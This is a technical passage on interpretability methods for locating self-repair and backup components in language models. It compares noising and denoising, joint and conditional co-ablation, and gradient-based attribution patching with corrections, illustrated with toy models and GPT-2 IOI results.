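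These interventions still differ from ordinary ablations. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a feature to the negative of its original value instead of to zero. If the feature is inactive on the opposite-answer prompt, this is a dose of -3, well beyond its value on either prompt. They also keep the attention patterns fixed and, in the acronym tests, choose the last layer of the range to give the largest effect on the answer. The results are good evidence that the connections in the graph exist, but they would tend to underestimate self-repair. Measuring self-repair would also require ablating the same features with attention and all later layers free to respond. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes these graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets the user set features to any value and observe the output.

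## Patching direction and joint ablation

Most of the ablations described so far start with a run on the original prompt and damage part of it. A researcher can also do the reverse by running the model on the donor prompt and restoring one component's output from the original run. A component can look vital in one experiment and useless in the other, even though both exchange the same two activations.

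### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the original prompt clean and the donor prompt corrupted. Noising puts a component's corrupted output into the clean run, which is the same as resample ablation with a matched donor. Denoising puts the component's clean output into the corrupted run. In both cases, later components recompute their outputs from the changed input.

Comparing the two takes four runs. Let $Y_{11}$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt and $Y_{00}$ the difference between the same two names on the corrupted prompt. The first digit gives the prompt that the rest of the model processes, and the second gives the source of the component's output, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The effects are then

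$$\text{noising effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}$$

They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because the component's output is then the only source of clean information. In a noising run, information from the clean prompt also reaches later components by every other route, and the score depends on how the component's output combines with that information. A positive interaction means the component contributes more when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means it contributes less.

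A small change to version L of the toy model shows how masking can produce a negative interaction. Suppose B responds to a name only if the name occurs in the prompt, and otherwise writes nothing. On the clean prompt, setting H to zero lowers the logit from 1.2 to 1, so noising gives 0.2. On the corrupted prompt, H and B both write 0, and restoring H to 2 raises the logit from 0 to 2, so denoising gives 2. The interaction is therefore -1.8.

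Denoising unmasks H here only because the corrupted prompt disables B. If B followed its usual rule on both prompts, noising and denoising would each give 0.2 and the interaction would be zero, so close agreement between the two scores is not evidence that a component is not masked.

### Both scores for the IOI heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts were matched donors with three new names. The table gives some of the results, with each head's rank out of 144 in brackets.

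| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | -2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | -1.558 | -0.473 (142nd) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3rd) | -0.443 | 0.378 (10th) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | -0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5th) |
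| 10.7 | Negative name mover | -1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | -1.249 (144th) |

For 9.9, the sum is 2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294. This head has the largest denoising effect in the model but ranks only twelfth by noising. Name mover 9.6 ranks third from the bottom because ablating it alone raises the margin.

The choice of corrupted prompt probably explains much of this gap. When the researcher restores head 9.9's output in a prompt that doesn't mention Mary, head 10.7 has no "Mary" token to suppress, and no other head is already copying the name. The modified toy model behaves the same way.

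However, denoising effects are not shares of the clean margin. The effects of the three name movers add up to 4.48, while corrupting all 144 heads in the clean run lowers the margin by only 3.68. A large denoising effect shows what a component's output can do when the usual responses to it are missing.

Denoising can also miss heads that matter. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 8.6 all matter a great deal in the clean run, but restoring any one of them in the corrupted run does almost nothing. This is because the other heads that process repetition have no repeated name to work with, and the name movers could not copy "Mary" anyway, since the prompt doesn't contain that name.

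A circuit built from the 26 highest-ranked heads would differ between the two scores. The top 26 by noising include all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, while the top 26 by denoising include only 5.5 of them. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. Both rankings use averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

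### When the two scores agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by each score on several tasks and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
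| IOI, with new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They explain the pattern by how far the corruption moves the model's activations. Let $\delta_c$ be the change it causes in the component's output, and $\delta_r$ the change in everything that reaches later layers around the component. If $\bar{K}$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation between the four runs, then

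$$\text{interaction} = \delta_c^{\top}\,\bar{K}\,\delta_r$$

The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the later computation only adds the two changes. Similar prompts make both changes small. If the curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, while the component's own effect falls only to about half. The interaction therefore becomes a smaller part of the score as the prompts become more similar.

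The amount of text that changes predicts this distance poorly. In the Greater-Than task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted version only replaces the digits "32" with "01", but this change makes almost every ending correct. The two scores then disagree about as much as they do for IOI with new names.

Making the prompts more similar can also hide relevant heads. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the two names, the scores nearly agreed, but noising placed none of the four induction heads in the top 26. Swapping the names probably leaves the position of the repeated name unchanged, so the corrupted activations would still contain the information that the ablation should remove.

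The problem may not appear at all in tests on artificial models. In transformers whose weights come from known programs, the interaction was zero to within a tiny error for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of the 129 programs tested. Researchers often use such models to check circuit-finding methods, so a method could pass these checks and still fail on a language model.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

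*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in terms of logic gates. An AND gate passes a signal on only if all its inputs are present, while an OR gate needs just one. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. If $x$ is the sum of the heads' outputs, the gates are

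$$\text{AND} = \text{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad \text{OR} = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \text{ADDER} = \text{ReLU}(x)$$

Each head writes 1, except that $A_2$ writes 1.5 in the ADDER gate. Corrupting a head sets it to zero.

| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only $A_1$ clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $A_2$ clean | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of $A_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
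| Denoising effect of $A_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses the inputs to an OR gate because the remaining input keeps the output at 1. Denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate because restoring only one of them does not restore the output. A search that removes unimportant parts as it goes can find one of the OR inputs. Once it has removed $A_1$ without changing the output, $A_2$ becomes essential, so which input it keeps depends only on the order of the search.

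Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions and comparing the results. A connection that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, the method mislabels some ADDER connections as AND connections.

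In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, such as duplicate-token and previous-token heads feeding an induction head, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job. Removing a circuit found by patching in both directions damaged the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search missed fewer alternatives. The usual test, which keeps only the circuit, wouldn't have shown this difference, because the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

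The gates describe redundancy between inputs that are already active, so they don't quite describe a backup. In version S of the toy model, B starts writing only when H weakens. If B can do the same on the corrupted prompt, it will already be writing there, and restoring H will again have an effect of only 0.2. A search in either direction would then give H a low score.

### Ablating components together

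Joint ablation is a more direct test for redundancy. If $E(A)$ and $E(B)$ are the effects of ablating two components separately, the effect of ablating them together is

$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B)$$

where $X(A,B)$ is their cross-interaction. It is the amount by which either component's effect grows once the other is gone. A pair of OR inputs has a positive cross-interaction, because each matters more without the other. A pair of AND inputs has a negative one, because removing one already breaks the gate. With more than two components, the formula gains a term for every larger subset.

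For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. The effect was 0.374 for layer 1 alone and 0.517 for layer 2 alone. Ablating both had an effect of 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by a cross-interaction of 0.216. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates how much the model depends on the pair.

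Joint effects can also be smaller than expected. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by about 4.8, more than the 3.68 from corrupting every head in the model. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted. Testing these heads only with the circuit intact would therefore give the wrong sign for their effect when it is corrupted.

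Cross-interactions also distinguish relationships that a single component's interaction term cannot. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers all have positive interaction terms, but ablating an S-inhibition head makes the detection heads help less and the negative name movers hurt less. For instance, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 changes the effect of negative name mover 10.7 from -1.25 to -0.62.

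There are too many combinations of components to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 487,000 groups of three, and larger groups are even more numerous. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which components to ablate together.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this search by starting from a known primary set, such as the three name movers. Their method, conditional co-ablation, is to ablate that set and look for other components whose effects then grow.

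1. Run the intact model on a sample of prompts and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure the size of the change in the logits.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and store the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate again, and measure the size of the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

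To measure the size of a change, they use the whole vocabulary instead of the margin between two answers. If $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, and $p_i$ is that token's probability in the intact model, the size for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

This is the variance of the changes, weighted towards tokens to which the model assigned high probability. The method therefore needs neither correct answers nor gradients.

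Step 3 ablates the name movers together, so the change in a candidate's effect includes its interactions with every combination of them. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, because the method returns only the total.

Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had labelled. The ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup name mover ranks above a randomly chosen one of the remaining heads, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

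| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with a matched wrong primary set | 0.40 |

The gap between 0.758 and 0.941 comes from subtracting the effect in the intact model. Without that step, heads that always matter obscure those that matter only after the ablation.

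For the last row, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the output. Ablating these groups did not reveal the backups. The growth is therefore a response to losing the name movers in particular, not to any damage of that size.

Only eight of the 141 candidate heads count as backups, so a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still rank non-backups near the top. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads were backups. The labels also came from an experiment that knocked out the name movers, which could favour a method that knocks them out too. To check this, Gong and colleagues chose a second reference set of five heads using only their attention, copying behaviour and direct effects in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for ablating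 heads in the intact model.

### Do the selected heads do the repair?

A head's effect could grow without that head making up for the loss. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their intact outputs. The margin fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze random heads, although the random result varied widely. Freezing the eight labelled backups lowered the margin by 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which their direct contribution had grown, perhaps because other components do more when the backups are frozen.

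However, a set of heads that causes a bigger loss when frozen does not always match the labelled backups better. Freezing eight heads that tend to be active at the same time as the name movers caused a loss of 1.97, but only three of the eight were labelled as backups.

The researchers also tested whether adding the selected heads made the known circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from the full model and from the circuit alone (with all heads outside it ablated), and compared how much the margin fell in each case. The difference between the two drops, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the primary circuit. It fell to 0.24 when they added the eight selected heads and to 0.30 when they added the labelled backups. With random heads added, it was about 0.50.

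This test alone can't show that the method found the right heads. The simpler score without the subtraction reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although its top eight heads included only one labelled backup and freezing those eight caused a loss of just 0.03. When the researchers instead removed the selected heads along with the name movers, the resulting margins differed from those in the labelled backups' knockout by 0.99 on average, modestly less than the 1.24 for random heads.

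The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the average rank correlation between the score and the repair measured by freezing was only 0.12. In eight other models, ablating the selected heads along with the main induction heads always did more damage than ablating random ones, but the best gradient-based baseline did slightly better on average.

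### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in an intact model cannot always identify a backup. Suppose that a primary path has the value $q$, which is 1 when the path is present and 0 when a researcher removes it. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1, and the logit is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

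In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the logit is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient of the logit with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. Ablating $n$ also changes nothing, and its gradient is also 0, because $n$ doesn't appear in the formula. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from those three values is equal for both.

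Removing the primary path sets $q$ to 0, so the logit equals $b$. Ablating $b$ now lowers the logit from 1 to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

The proof covers only these three measurements. A researcher who inspected the weights could see that $b$ has a connection to the output and $n$ does not. In GPT-2 small, heads that attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" are good candidates for backups, and ranking heads by that attention alone gives an ROC-AUC of 0.96. But this requires knowing in advance what a backup should attend to, and a researcher is unlikely to know that for a newly fine-tuned model.

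The proof also assumes that the backup is completely inactive, but the backups in GPT-2 small are partly active. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average effect of ablating a labelled backup rose steadily from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This rise shows no sign of a threshold, so as a group these heads behave more like version L of the toy model than version S. A few of them could still have thresholds, because the effects are averaged over eight heads.

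### Which backups respond

The average also hides large differences between the heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of each labelled backup before and after ablating the name movers, using corrupted prompts with new names.

| Head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
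| 9.0 | Like a name mover | -0.024 | -0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | Favours "John" | -0.359 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | Attends to "John" and writes against him | 0.336 | 0.364 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers barely change. Head 10.2, which copies both names, rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 goes from hurting the right answer to helping it. Together, these two heads account for about four fifths of the group's total increase.

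The model's architecture explains part of this result. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so the ablation can't change these two heads' outputs, only how later components use them. Ablating the layer 9 name movers could change the outputs of heads 10.1 and 10.10. Those heads may write more towards "Mary" without having a larger total effect, if later components offset the increase.

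These measurements are consistent with the knockout results, which concern the group as a whole or the heads' direct effects, but they show that "backup" is a loose label. Conditional co-ablation ranked only half of the labelled backups in its top eight, and some of the others may not be backups in any useful sense.

The interaction term from noising and denoising measures how a head depends on the rest of the model as a whole, so it cannot identify which other components are involved. This makes it unreliable for finding backups. The term is -0.37 for head 10.10, which hardly responds when the name movers are removed, and only -0.07 for head 10.2, which responds strongly.

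### Cost and the need for a primary set

Conditional co-ablation needs two runs over the prompt sample for each candidate, plus one run with the primary set ablated and one with the model intact. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small took about six seconds, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took about six minutes.

The larger obstacle is that the researcher must already know at least some of the primary set. Ablating only one of the three name movers also gave an ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding one unrelated head to the three lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

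In model diffing, the flagged component can serve as the primary set. If ablating it makes another component matter much more, the flagged component was probably doing something that the other can partly take over. The researcher can then ablate both and check whether the new behaviour weakens by more than the sum of their separate effects. She should test flagged components one at a time or in small groups, because a long list may include false positives.

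Finding no growth is weaker evidence that the flagged component is idle. The main experiments scored only attention heads, although MLP layers and the final normalisation can also compensate. The ranking also favours components whose effects get larger, so it can miss one that compensates by doing less harm to the right answer. When the name movers are removed, the effect of head 10.7 on the margin changes from -1.25 to +0.27. That change helps the right answer a great deal, but the effect is now smaller in magnitude, which tends to lower the head's score. A researcher looking for masking should therefore also examine components with strongly negative growth.

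### Testing every subset

The usual test of whether the components outside a proposed circuit can be ignored is to ablate them all at once, which can hide components that cancel. Suppose component A contributes 2 to the answer, U contributes 1 and V contributes -1. Ablating U and V together leaves the total at 2, so they seem irrelevant, but ablating only U lowers it to 1 and ablating only V raises it to 3.

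Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard by requiring every subset that contains the important components to reproduce the model's output. A alone would fail this test. They apply it to small pieces of a model's weight matrices, which can span several attention heads. They use the test both to train the division into pieces and to judge that division.

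With 100 components outside the important set, there are $2^{100}$ subsets to check. An earlier version of the method sampled combinations at random, but Bushnaq and colleagues search for the ablations, including partial ones, that do the most damage. A random sample could easily miss a rare harmful combination, so if a deliberate search finds none, that is stronger evidence that none exists, though the search may also miss some. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

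Even this standard does not detect every backup. In an OR gate, a researcher could label $A_1$ as important and $A_2$ as irrelevant, and every subset containing $A_1$ would still give the right output. The test misses $A_2$ because $A_2$ matters only when $A_1$ is removed, and the test never removes $A_1$.

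## Gradient-based attribution

Ablating components one at a time takes at least one model run per component, and models have many small components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count about 2.7 billion neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model if each neuron counts separately at every position of a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these ablations at once. The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly with each component's output, and self-repair can break that assumption.

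### The estimate and its cost

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a component's output gives the rate at which the margin changes when that output changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the whole change that an ablation would make gives the estimate:

$$\text{estimated total effect} = (o - o')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial o}$$

Here $o$ is the component's intact output, $o'$ is the replacement, and the gradient comes from the intact run. If a neuron's activation is 5, the donor's is 1 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

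The model runs forward once on the original prompt and once on the donor prompt, which gives every $o$ and $o'$. One backward pass through the original run then gives the gradients for every component. These three passes are enough for a pair of prompts, however many components there are.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over many pairs, so that a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others doesn't seem irrelevant. The average therefore doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts.

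Attribution patching uses a linear estimate, so its estimate for a pair of components is always the sum of its estimates for each one. It therefore cannot show that two components matter more together than separately.

### Compensation that the gradient includes

It is easy to assume that gradients bypass self-repair, since nothing has been removed from the model when they are computed. But the backward pass goes through every later component, so the gradient includes the way those components would respond to a small change. In the toy model, where the logit is the sum of what H and B write, the gradient is

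$$\frac{dY}{dH} = 1 + \frac{dB}{dH}$$

In version L, B writes $1 - 0.9H$, so the gradient is 1 - 0.9 = 0.1 and the estimate for reducing H from 2 to 0 is 0.2. In version S, B writes nothing until H falls below 1.5, so a small change to H doesn't affect B. The gradient is 1 and the estimate is 2. The true total effect is 0.2 in both versions.

| H set to | Direct effect, both versions | L: estimate | L: total effect | S: estimate | S: total effect |
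|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| -1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0 |

The gradient thus includes compensation that is already active in the intact model and responds in proportion to a change, but it misses compensation that starts only after a large change. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, make the same point about layer normalisation. Standard gradients include its rescaling of the remaining components, so they underestimate the effect of the component under study.

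The table suggests that gradient estimates can help distinguish the two kinds of masking. If a masked component's gradient estimate is close to its total effect, a later component probably counteracts it all the time, as in version L. If the estimate is close to the direct effect, a backup may be switching on during the ablation, as in version S. I derived this test from a toy model, and researchers would need to check it on real components whose type of masking they already know.

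The comparison works only if all three figures use the same prompt and the same replacement, and if the replacement is strong enough to reach the backup's threshold. Other nonlinearities can also separate the estimate from the total effect, but milder ablations help to distinguish them from a threshold. With a threshold, the estimate and the measured effect agree up to that point and then diverge abruptly, while with a smooth curve they diverge from the start and the gap grows roughly with the square of the change. If most later units respond almost linearly, as Ahmad and colleagues found, the estimate and the ablation will usually agree, and only the direct effect will reveal the masking.

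The result also depends on which run supplies the gradient. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that noising and denoising measure different effects. A gradient from the corrupted run estimates the denoising effect. If B in version L responds only to names in the prompt, the gradient for H is 0.1 on the clean prompt but 1 on the corrupted one. In version S, a gradient taken with H already at zero is -0.2, so the estimate is -0.4, which has the wrong sign.

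### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching ranks low despite their large total effect. One common cause of these low rankings is saturated attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score by comparing that position's key with the current query, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When a weight is close to 0 or 1, a small change in the score hardly affects it, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change in the score would matter.

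For example, suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.993. If a donor's key lowers that score by 10, the weight falls by 0.987 to 0.007. The gradient estimate of this drop is 0.066, about fifteen times too small.

The query-key fix recalculates this step instead of approximating it. For each query or key, it computes the attention weights that the donor's value would produce, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. It treats only the rest of the model as linear. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

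Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on Pythia-12B with a prompt to name Barcelona's country and a donor prompt about Beijing. For many of the queries and keys that attribution patching wrongly ranked low, the replacement changed the attention weights a lot, which fits the explanation. The fix corrected most of these mistakes.

### Cancelling direct and indirect effects

Masking can also make gradient-based estimates inaccurate. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can be large compared with the total effect. In version L, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is -1.8, so the total effect is 0.2. If nonlinearity made the gradient overstate the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total would be 2 - 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. A masked component is therefore easy to miss, because its total effect is small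 and the estimate may be much smaller.

Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer's output each time. Blocking a layer in this way has the same effect on the estimate as freezing it at its intact output. If the layer was responsible for the cancellation, the direct effect becomes visible. For a model with $N$ layers, the combined score is

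$$\text{GradDrop score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\big|\text{estimate with layer } \ell \text{ blocked}\big|$$

GradDrop divides by $N-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the toy model has twelve layers and only B responds to H. With the mistaken original estimate of 0.02, blocking B's layer gives 2, blocking H's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.02, so the score is 2.2/11 = 0.2. If the original estimate had been an accurate 0.2, the score would be about 0.36. GradDrop is therefore better suited to ranking components than to measuring their effects.

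To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for the neurons whose ranks GradDrop had corrected most. In Pythia-12B, three neurons stood out. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with 10 for H and a median of 0.77 among neurons that have any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, and so a ratio of 0, which means any cancellation must have been between two indirect paths.

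AtP\* combines attribution patching, the query-key fix and GradDrop. GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts and often disappears in the average. It also needs up to one backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for single pairs of prompts, and the simpler versions for larger sets.

Kramár and colleagues judged all of these methods by how well they predict total effects, so a scan that correctly gives a masked component a low score has succeeded. They acknowledge that this could hide important components, and suggest that GradDrop partly makes up for it because one of its terms removes the later component's response. They also question whether a fast approximation should look for components with large direct effects, since calculating direct effects for every component already takes little compute.

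### Attention weights that replace one another

Compensation can also occur within a single attention head. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two positions that contain the same information. If a researcher lowers the score of one position, the softmax moves the attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

The gradient is also zero in this case. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$ and $s_j$ its weight, and let $g_j$ be the rate at which the output would change if only that weight changed. Then

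$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one attention score takes weight from the other positions, so the score's attribution depends on how its position's contribution differs from theirs. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every score's attribution is close to zero. The head may still depend heavily on attending to at least one of them, which ablating all their scores together would show.

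Edin and colleagues searched the most influential 1% of attention weights for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and contributed almost equally. Every input had some, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together did more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each separately.

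Their method, gradient interaction modifications or GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward pass alone.

- **Softer attention.** It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. Positions with different information then count for more. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and only the first two positions contribute, with $g = 1$, the gradient for either score is about 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the formula gives about 0.04 (or half that if the gradient also includes the division by the temperature).
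- **Frozen normalisation.** It treats the size by which layer normalisation divides as a constant, which removes the rescaling from the gradient.
- **Halved products.** It divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, with $x = 3$, their product is 180. Setting $x$ to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts 360 because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

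Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that scores circuits of various sizes by how much of the model's performance they preserve. GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version based on integrated gradients, 0.93 for ordinary gradients and 0.27 for randomly chosen connections. GIM also beat ablating each connection separately in two of the three cases where that was feasible, and did slightly worse in the third, GPT-2 small's IOI task (2.24 against 2.30). On the benchmark's other measure, for which the researchers ignored the signs of the attribution scores, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

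The softer attention may not be the main reason for these results. Edin and colleagues tested each change by leaving it out, though on the task of finding which input words influence an answer, which takes less compute. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the main score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softer attention, to 0.37 without the frozen normalisation, and to 0.09 without the halving.

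GIM is poor at predicting the effect of ablating one head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured each method's error on the five components with the largest total effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 18% for plain attribution patching and 55% for GIM. GIM was significantly worse in 12 of 13 comparisons, partly because it is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together. GIM's estimate still includes compensation by later heads, so it would not unmask H in version L.

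In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) change the backward pass differently, holding both the attention weights and the normalisation constant and treating part of each activation function as fixed. Across 100 pairs of IOI prompts, their estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large correlated at 0.956 with the measured total effects, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching.

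Holding attention constant also removes any compensation that depends on where later heads attend. Much of the compensation for masking the name movers in GPT-2 small seems to depend on this. For such heads, the method should give an estimate closer to the direct effect, so it may be accurate for MLP outputs without accurately estimating the total effects of masking attention heads.

### Correcting for curvature

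*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early test of attribution patching on the connections between components, found only a weak match with real ablations. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. For one outlying connection, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the replacement got stronger, so the gradient at the start overestimated the full effect. Both ordinary saturation and a backup that switches on late would produce a similar pattern.

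Zhang and Wang estimate how much such curvature matters. If $\delta = o' - o$ is the change in the component's output and $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, then

$$\text{total effect} = \text{estimate} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} M\,\delta - \text{remainder}$$

The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient-based estimate. When the score is close to 1, curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. Computing the second-order term requires differentiating twice but not constructing the full Hessian matrix.

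One study found that most of the curvature comes from the later layers of the network, not from the neuron's own activation function. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse.

In a test on 3,600 components in Pythia-410M, a reliability score above 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with an error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large, so the score is better for finding possible mistakes than for confirming them.

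Adding the middle term to the estimate gives a second-order correction. If the change is too large for the curvature at its starting point to give an accurate estimate, the researcher can split the change into steps and recalculate both derivatives at each step. The table gives the errors on the five most important heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
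|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

With five steps, the correction removes more than four fifths of the error for IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, but it barely helps with factual recall in the largest Gemma model. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error, and five steps reduce it only slightly. The correction improved the ranking of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, a previous-token head that ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 indicated the problem, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

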